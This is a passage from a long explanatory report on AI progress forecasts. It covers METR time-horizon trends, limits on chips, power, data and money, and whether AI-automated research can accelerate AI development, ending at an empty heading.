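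The estimate for Opus 4.6 is also uncertain. Its range is 5.3 to 66 hours, and most reasonable changes to the analysis lower the estimate. METR (2026) found that excluding publicly available tasks cuts it to 7 hours 11 minutes. But even the low end of the range, 5.3 hours (318 minutes), is well above 200 minutes.

The second model is harder to reject on this evidence alone, because it did not predict flattening until the middle of 2026. Until about July, its forecast was nearly the same as METR's seven-month trend, which reaches roughly four hours by then. Opus 4.6 had probably passed that by February, and later AI models went further.

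### Evidence from later in 2026

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a fairer test. The research group fitted eight kinds of curve to the data available at a given date, checked their predictions against later models, then moved the date forward and repeated the process. It did this for four measures of capability:

- METR's time horizons, on a logarithmic scale
- The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks
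- An index of mathematics benchmarks
- An index from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems

The first three had sped up. A pair of straight lines predicted them best, one for reasoning models and one for the others, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not been training models for those conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect.

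Epoch AI did not directly test the Pennsylvania model, because none of its eight curves was an S-curve. Some were made of separate straight segments, however, and could have shown a slowdown. Both groups think reasoning drove the recent growth. They disagree about whether the gains from reasoning are close to ending, and the data in April showed no sign that they were.

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post from early 2026, made a similar argument for an eventual slowdown. It predicted that the pace would drop in 2026 or 2027, once the type of training behind reasoning models made up a large share of spending on computing. The slowdown hadn't arrived by November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues at METR again reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, equivalent to tenfold growth a year, with horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

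These figures show no clear sign of further acceleration either. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days METR calculated in January for models since 2024. Going from 12 hours in February to 27 in November would be only one doubling in about eight months. But METR changed its tasks in between, and the 12-hour estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, so this is weak evidence of a slowdown. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic, although much of the evidence METR saw has several plausible interpretations.

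### When models might reach a month-long task

Kwa and colleagues chose 167 hours, a month of full-time work, as a milestone, partly because new employees often start to be useful after about a month. That is 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. The table counts from 20 November 2026. Its last column assumes that the 80% horizon is still a fifth of the 50% horizon.

| Doubling time | 167 hours at 50% success | 167 hours at 80% success |
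|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | September 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4.3 months (since 2023, expanded tasks) | October 2027 | August 2028 |
| 7 months (METR's original trend) | June 2028 | October 2029 |
| 12 months (a marked slowdown) | July 2029 | November 2031 |

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues expected a model to reach this milestone between late 2028 and early 2031. Even if growth now slowed to its old pace of doubling every seven months, a model would reach it slightly before late 2028.

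The starting point could be wrong. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift all the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would move the dates by about four months at the fast pace and eight at the slow one. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

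The time a task takes people may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each task was for AI and compared this with how long it took people. For tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes, the two were hardly related. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Models moved through this easier range mainly in 2023 and 2024, so it can't explain the fast growth since then. There could be a similar range among longer tasks, but there is too little data to tell.

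The largest uncertainty is whether the growth rate will hold, which depends on what is driving it. The dates in the table assume the trend continues, so a change in the supply of computing power or in the pace of research would alter all of them.

### Too few long tasks

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January set would take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. None would take longer than 30 hours. By February the best models could do most of the tasks, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

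A test can give strange results when a model passes nearly all of its tasks. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. This is because occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which then reaches 50% at a longer task length. A few tasks can also change the estimate a lot. The 40% drop when the public tasks are excluded came almost entirely from a few machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well.

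METR's harder tasks help, but models will outgrow them too. Timing two people on each of 50 month-long tasks would take 16,700 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. If models outgrow the tests faster than researchers can build new ones, a flat line on the chart may only mean that the tests are too easy.

### Reliability above 50%

Many uses need much better than even odds. With a 50% horizon of 27 hours and the same β as before, METR's formula gives:

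| Success rate | Task length |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.1 hours |
| 99% | 8 minutes |

The last row is very rough. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects horizons at higher reliability levels to follow the same trend. If so, requiring higher reliability delays when AI reaches a given horizon but doesn't prevent it. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the 80% horizon is about eight months behind the 50% horizon.

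### Untidy work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both.

The people METR timed were also new to each project. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a newcomer 27 hours might therefore take a maintainer 1.5 to 5 hours.

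In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares extrapolated horizons with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on 1 September, Naam's extrapolation gives 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure, which works out to about 12 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

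Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation. Naam converted scores on Epoch AI's index into time horizons and got almost 27 hours at 80% success, whereas METR's November figure of 27 hours is for 50% success. If the 80% horizon is about five hours, the gap with OpenAI's figure shrinks from 133-fold to about 27-fold, which is still very large. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses, and that would limit success rates however good the models became.

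Models also fell short in other tests. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on real work from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

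Low performance on untidy work doesn't show that AI is levelling off there, however. Critics would need measurements over time that show progress slowing. Naam's comparison from June to October offers some evidence of this kind, but it covers only four months at one company. METR has found exponential growth in several other fields, at very different levels of capability, so AI's progress on untidy work could be years behind its progress on software and still be fast.

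### How past AI forecasts have done

The Foundation for American Innovation says people have repeatedly underestimated the pace of AI progress. It calls this "exponential blindness" and cites the Pennsylvania paper as one case. Some extrapolations have also been too cautious. Researchers used data from 2019 to April 2026 to forecast that models working without writing out their reasoning would reach a time horizon of 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had already reached that level by September.

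These misses are correlated, since one unexpectedly good year for AI would make many forecasts look too low at once. Earlier forecasters often overestimated progress instead. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

In January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 scored 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast was much too conservative. METR's figure in November was 27 hours. The tasks had changed by then, but the January forecast, which Cotra had based mainly on the long-run trend, now looks about right.

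## Whether chips, power, data and money for AI can keep growing

METR's time-horizon trend will continue only as long as its causes do. Developers improve AI by training models with more computing power, or "compute", and by getting more out of each unit of it. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying the compute used in training by the gains in algorithmic efficiency. A method that reaches the same performance with a third of the compute therefore triples effective compute.

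Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, split the yearly growth of effective compute into three factors:

1.5 (computing power per dollar) × 2.5 (spending on hardware) × 3 (better algorithms) ≈ 11

They round this down to tenfold a year. Shortages of chips, electricity or money would slow hardware growth. A shortage of training data would mostly slow algorithmic gains, because estimates of those gains usually include the benefits of better data.

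### How fast computing power is growing

Published growth rates vary widely because they measure different things. The table uses estimates from three Epoch AI sources: *Data Insights*, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) and a summary of long-run trends.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold to date, latest year | 2.6-fold |
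| Capacity to run AI agents, latest year | 4.6-fold |
| OpenAI's total computing power, 2023–2025 | 4-fold |
| Computing used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | 5-fold |

Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) reports that quarterly additions grew about sixfold a year in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chip after ChatGPT came out. Growth has slowed since then. It may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and any further slowdown could reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. Capacity to run agents has grown faster than raw computing power, largely because newer chips are better suited to the work. That helps developers serve customers, but it doesn't increase the size of training runs as much.

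OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that they used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world total triples, they will reach 80% in a little under five years. If the world total instead grows at its more recent rate of 2.6-fold a year, they will reach 80% in just over three years, in early 2029. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as chip production.

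Growth in the length of training runs, which also adds to training compute, may end sooner. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year. Runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, and if the trend continues, developers will reach that length around 2027. If training compute has been growing fivefold a year, growth would then slow to about 3.6-fold a year, unless developers added chips faster to compensate.

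### Chips

An AI chip needs advanced logic circuits, stacks of fast memory, and "packaging" that joins them closely. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging, but only about 12% of advanced logic production, according to Epoch AI. Chipmakers can therefore still move logic production from phones and laptops to AI. Little memory or packaging is left to divert, so further growth depends on new factories.

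Suppliers have already overcome a shortage of chip packaging, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* identifies as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Production can also increase quickly. The total computing power of the Google-designed chips that Broadcom ships doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

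Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply this year. The hourly price of renting one had risen by about 30% by May, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. These are signs that chips are scarce and that developers have a reason to pay for more.

### Electricity, building times and local opposition

OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. The company expects to pass 10 GW in 2027. AI worldwide already draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

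Getting so much power to one place is harder. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reposts an Epoch AI forecast that no site will be much larger than the current leader, Colossus 2 in Memphis, until the second half of 2027. Epoch AI expects the record to return to its trend in late 2027 or early 2028.

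Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and using it. If the projects developers start grow fourfold a year, they become ten times as large every 1.7 years. But each tenfold step also takes a year longer to finish, so finished capacity grows tenfold only every 2.7 years, or about 2.4-fold a year.

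Residents often object to data centres because of noise, water use and electricity bills. Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months. Most of these were delays, and a developer that loses one site can look for another. Anthropic's current expansion uses five sites from several developers, so no single town can stop it. Opposition did more damage to nuclear power, but utilities could burn coal instead, whereas AI developers have no comparable substitute for data centres. They will probably pay more or move before they give up. A state or national ban would be much harder to avoid.

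### Training data

A language model first learns by predicting text from a huge collection, a stage called pretraining. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and would grow by only 50% by 2030. Images, video and audio might triple the usable total.

A common rule is that training data should grow with the square root of compute, so if compute grows fourfold each year, data should double. Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 27 trillion words. Doubling that every year would use up 500 trillion words around 2029. Much of the web is junk, which brings the date closer, but developers can reuse some text, which delays it. *Slowdown After 2028* also projects that natural text will run out around the end of the decade.

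Developers already train models on synthetic data, meaning text that models generate themselves, and on problems with checkable answers. Genewein and colleagues think such methods may overcome the data shortage fairly smoothly, but there is little public evidence. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using every combination of the public datasets and training methods of 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. If synthetic data proved a poor substitute, the larger of these two sources of progress would stop. Patel and Han did not test whether it would, and say they have no particular reason to expect it. They also doubt that data quality matters as much for very large models, which have the capacity to learn from worse text.

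### Investment and revenue

Total spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of US GDP. Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $47 billion in May, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion in February. Comparing these figures exaggerates the gap between spending and revenue, because other companies use most of the hardware and it will last for several years. Still, as of June, the five largest cloud companies' capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter, so they have to borrow more of the money.

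Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI chips and data centres. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) looks at Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since committed $34.5 billion for chips and $15.2 billion for five data centres. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the chip lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders with that promise accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt, while those without it wanted 8.5%. Those without it are also repaid last, so the promise explains only part of the difference. Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit, and that sites with power and permits are scarcer. But Broadcom and Google, which backs the data centres, both profit from the AI boom, so in a slump they would have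 to pay the most on their promises just as their AI business shrank.

The Information reports the opposite view, that capital is now the main bottleneck. Nvidia's chief executive has said a gigawatt of capacity costs up to $50 billion. Meeting the demand that the consultancy McKinsey projects for 2030 could cost almost $7 trillion.

The two views are compatible if money becomes the limit later. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, growing fourfold a year would require capital spending to more than double every year. If spending doubled every year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of today's US GDP. That could happen only if AI had already sped up economic growth dramatically.

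Forecasters have expected a slowdown before. In 2022 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that AI would have to rely less on increases in compute, shortly before the largest investment boom in the industry's history. In September 2025 Epoch AI thought that scaling was likely to slow soon, but a year later Anthropic's spending on compute was still growing fourfold a year. The case for a slowdown at the end of the decade is stronger, because it is based on the size of the whole economy.

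### How much progress comes from algorithms

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combines many benchmarks into a single capability scale and compares models' scores with the compute used to train them. It estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Other estimates range from about threefold to 60-fold. A reply to *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues that the 60-fold figure depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

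Patel and Han's results imply much slower progress. Their two factors multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. But Patel and Han used only public methods, small models and pretraining, and some methods help mainly at large scale.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports the higher estimates in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), writing that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, while xAI used about five times that for Grok 4 in 2025. A comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. Kaplan also says that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. If they were too high mainly for recent models,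 outside researchers will have underestimated the gains from algorithms.

This makes a shortage of chips for training look less threatening. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

### What a compute slowdown would do

If algorithms improve sixfold a year and training compute grows fourfold, effective compute grows 24-fold a year. If growth in training compute falls to twofold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps are equal multiples, this is only about 22% slower, since ln 12 / ln 24 = 0.78.

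That calculation assumes algorithms go on improving at the same pace. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume instead that the pace depends on the computing available for experiments. If A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is experimental compute, then

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

This is close to Bloom and colleagues' equation for chips, with experimental compute in place of researchers. After a few months of adjustment, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Halving E's growth rate on a log scale therefore halves A's. In the example, algorithmic growth falls from sixfold to √6, or about 2.4-fold.

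The truth may lie in between, because researchers' labour matters too. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute a weight of 0.45. The middle row of the table uses those weights in Whitfill and colleagues' equation. It assumes that labour and compute had been growing equally fast and that only compute slows.

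| What algorithmic progress depends on | Growth in algorithms | Growth in effective compute | Slowdown on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither input slows it | 6-fold | 12-fold | 22% |
| Labour and compute | 4.0-fold | 8.0-fold | 34% |
| Compute alone | 2.4-fold | 4.9-fold | 50% |

Slower growth in training runs could also reduce the benefit of algorithms that work best at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that saves 10% at one scale and makes training four times as efficient at a scale 100,000 times larger. Davidson guesses that the effect is small over the few months between measurements.

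### Forecasts of the time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues use their model to forecast time horizons, assuming that the horizon is a power of effective compute. If compute growth halves, horizon growth therefore halves too. To check this assumption, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since the models in each family were built with the same methods. A straight line on logarithmic axes explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. However, the largest models fell somewhat below the line, and two families are not much evidence.

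They then used OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which its compute growth slows from about 2028. On that forecast, a model would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. The delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them must happen after the slowdown begins.

The link between compute and time horizons has not been as steady as the model requires. The horizon's doubling time has fallen from about seven months to 3.6 months, yet the table of growth rates shows no matching jump in compute. *METR Time Horizons* had already noted that progress sped up in 2024 and 2025 without faster growth in compute costs, and attributed the speedup to new methods such as training models to reason. The model also excludes the possibility that AI researchers speed up their own work without more computing.

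Today's faster pace changes the dates a lot. If compute growth halved immediately and the model were right, the doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to 7.2, close to METR's original trend. AI models would then reach a year-long task, about 2,000 hours, in August 2030 instead of October 2028. But limits on chips and money seem more likely to slow compute growth around 2029, and if the current pace lasts until then, AI models will already have reached year-long tasks.

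## Whether AI can speed up AI research faster than the research gets harder

A better AI model can do some of the research that leads to its successor, whereas a faster aircraft doesn't help engineers design the next one. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". This feedback is the main reason to expect AI to follow a different pattern from earlier technologies. In Kurzweil's loop, better tools help human researchers, but the number of researchers still limits progress. If AI becomes good enough, it will add to that number by doing the research itself.

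### The feedback model

Bloom and colleagues' equation for research, with one addition, is

growth rate of A = αA^(−β) × S^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI algorithms, S is research effort, and β measures how quickly research gets harder as A rises. The new term, λ, is less than 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

Until recently, S grew mainly because companies hired people. Suppose instead that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Algorithms that are twice as efficient let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so S is proportional to A and the equation becomes

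growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. If β is greater, ideas get harder to find faster than the number of AI researchers grows, and progress slows. The usual summary is the ratio r = λ/β, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes a year.

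| r | Fifth doubling takes | Tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 39 months | 174 months | 53 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 7.6 months | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 3 months | 2 weeks | 3.3 years |

Ten doublings make algorithms about a thousand times as efficient, so small differences in r matter a lot, but nobody knows r nearly that precisely. In 2025 Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimated it at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Researchers at Epoch AI got about 0.8 from the history of the chess program Stockfish, and more than 1 for some other kinds of software. Bloom and colleagues' figures for β would imply an r of about 5 for computer chips and less than a third for the whole US economy.

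The ratio r won't stay constant either, and must eventually fall below 1, because algorithms can't become infinitely efficient. Genewein and colleagues note that frictions usually turn accelerating growth into an S-curve long before it becomes infinite, but that nobody knows when this would happen to automated AI research.

### When only part of the work speeds up

AI does not yet do all the research, and the parts it can't do limit the benefit from the parts it can. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

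1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose 80% of research work becomes ten times faster. That 80% now takes 8% of the original time, the other 20% takes as long as before, and the whole job takes 28%. It is therefore 3.6 times faster. Even if the 80% took no time at all, the job would be only five times faster.

| Share of work that speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
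| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |

Once AI is fast at most research tasks, making it even faster at them achieves little compared with extending it to new ones. If AI speeds up each task it does tenfold, raising its share of tasks from 80% to 95% nearly doubles the overall speedup.

*When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human review had become a bottleneck. An AI reviewer now reads every proposed change before engineers merge it. Anthropic estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Companies can therefore move work from the slow part of a process to the fast part, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that the split between them is fixed.

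### Whether experiments would hold research back

The slow part that is hardest to remove may be the experiments, because they need chips. Forethought and Epoch AI have disagreed about how much this matters. Economists would express the question as how easily labour can substitute for compute. If the two are equally important, and research labour grows by a factor of L while experimental compute stays fixed, research speeds up by a factor of

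(½L^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ describes how easy substitution is. At −1, the formula matches Amdahl's law with half the work speeding up. As ρ approaches 0, the speed-up approaches the square root of L, which has no upper limit.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | None |

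Davidson thinks ρ is probably close to zero, because a large AI workforce could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, and learn more from small models. Researchers at Epoch AI think the bottleneck matters more. They argue that labour is a poor substitute for capital in most industries, and that some methods work only at large scale, so researchers have to test them in large, expensive runs. AI companies have also expanded their staff and computing together, which makes it hard to tell from past progress what either would have achieved alone.

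In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to try to estimate how easily labour can substitute for compute in AI research. Labour substituted easily in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another, which assumed that useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs. They couldn't tell from the data which version was right.

We can't settle the question from today's pace either. With ten times the labour, the four rows of the table range only from 1.8 to 3.2, well within the error of current measurements. The rows differ greatly only at speed-ups that no company has reached.

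The bottleneck also lowers r. Suppose r was 1.2 in a period when labour and compute grew together. If only labour grows after that, and ρ is 0, r halves to 0.6, and the feedback alone no longer makes progress accelerate. In practice, companies also keep adding chips, which run more experiments and more AI researchers. Progress could then be much faster than before, even without runaway acceleration.

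### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on models, computing, staffing and AI use.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

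METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though this is much less certain than the acceleration itself. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

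The speed-up was larger than the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected. He had forecast 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks as well.

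### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result.

AI researchers speed up only the algorithmic part of growth in effective compute. If algorithms had been improving sixfold a year and training compute had been growing fourfold, algorithms would have supplied about 56% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Doubling the overall growth rate through algorithms alone would require them to improve about 2.8 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

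Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally and only labour increases, making progress 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour, the square of the speed-up. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for today is a factor of ten, and Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

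A factor of ten is surprising because METR also found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers saw "signs of life". Self-reports are also unreliable. In March 2026 the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that they produced four times as much with AI, but Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

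Tadepalli proposes a simpler explanation, that Anthropic gave its researchers more compute for experiments as AI made them more productive. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from compute for experiments. If labour and compute for experiments grew in proportion, then on Tadepalli's weighting only about 55% of the speed-up that METR attributed to AI would be due to labour. AI's share of the total speed-up would fall from 80% to about 44%. However, Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than observing it directly. If the explanation is right, further acceleration would also depend more heavily on the supply of chips.

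### Or is it reasoning, arriving late?

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance caused Anthropic's speed-up at all. On Epoch AI's index, each company's rate of improvement has about doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason, and Anthropic's not until late 2025. Nobody credited AI coding agents for OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning a year later.

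This is consistent with METR's estimate shrinking to 1.4 when it includes other developers, although METR gives other possible reasons. It also fits Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as others. A one-off change in training should leave progress at a steady new pace, while strong feedback should make the pace keep rising. One year of noisy scores is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

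Some new evidence from OpenAI is harder to explain by reasoning, because it comes from base models, which have not yet been trained to reason. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses how well 13 OpenAI models predicted a fixed sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity, which falls as predictions improve, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. This shows that something besides reasoning sped up, but not that AI systems doing research were responsible, since larger training runs or better data could also explain the change.

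### How well AI does research tasks

Data on individual tasks measure AI's contribution more directly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

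Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and handing it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task.

| Agent's success rate | Average time the researcher spends | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.8 hours | 1.1 |
| 46% | 2.1 hours | 1.4 |
| 79% | 1.1 hours | 2.7 |

A 46% success rate is therefore useful but far from enough to transform research on its own. The gain could be larger than the rate suggests, because a failed attempt may still contain useful work and a researcher can run several agents at once. It could also be smaller if researchers miss some of the agents' errors. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the figure doesn't show how agents would do on all tasks of that length, or whether the completed tasks mattered much for developing the next model.

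Counting code has similar problems. Anthropic calls its eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa argues that the increase still implies researchers are more than twice as productive, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old (Kwa, 2026). This is his personal view, and some of his colleagues reject it.

AI can already beat people easily on a task with a clear goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Its best model in May 2025 achieved a threefold speed-up, and by April 2026 this had risen to 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. But Anthropic points out that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was.

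AI did much worse on a problem that people had already worked on intensively. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement cost roughly $2,500 in human labour. After spending more than $10,000 on agents, METR estimated the agents' "expenditure horizon", a measure of how much research spending they could use productively, at only $0 to $3,000. These were preliminary runs from July, and the agents have probably improved since. Still, the leading laboratories' training methods are more like the speedrun than like unoptimised code, because good researchers have already found most of the easy gains.

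Choosing what to work on is also harder for AI than doing the work. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models for a better next step. In April 2026, an AI judge preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. But in 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

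### The slowdown hypothesis and Yudkowsky's reply

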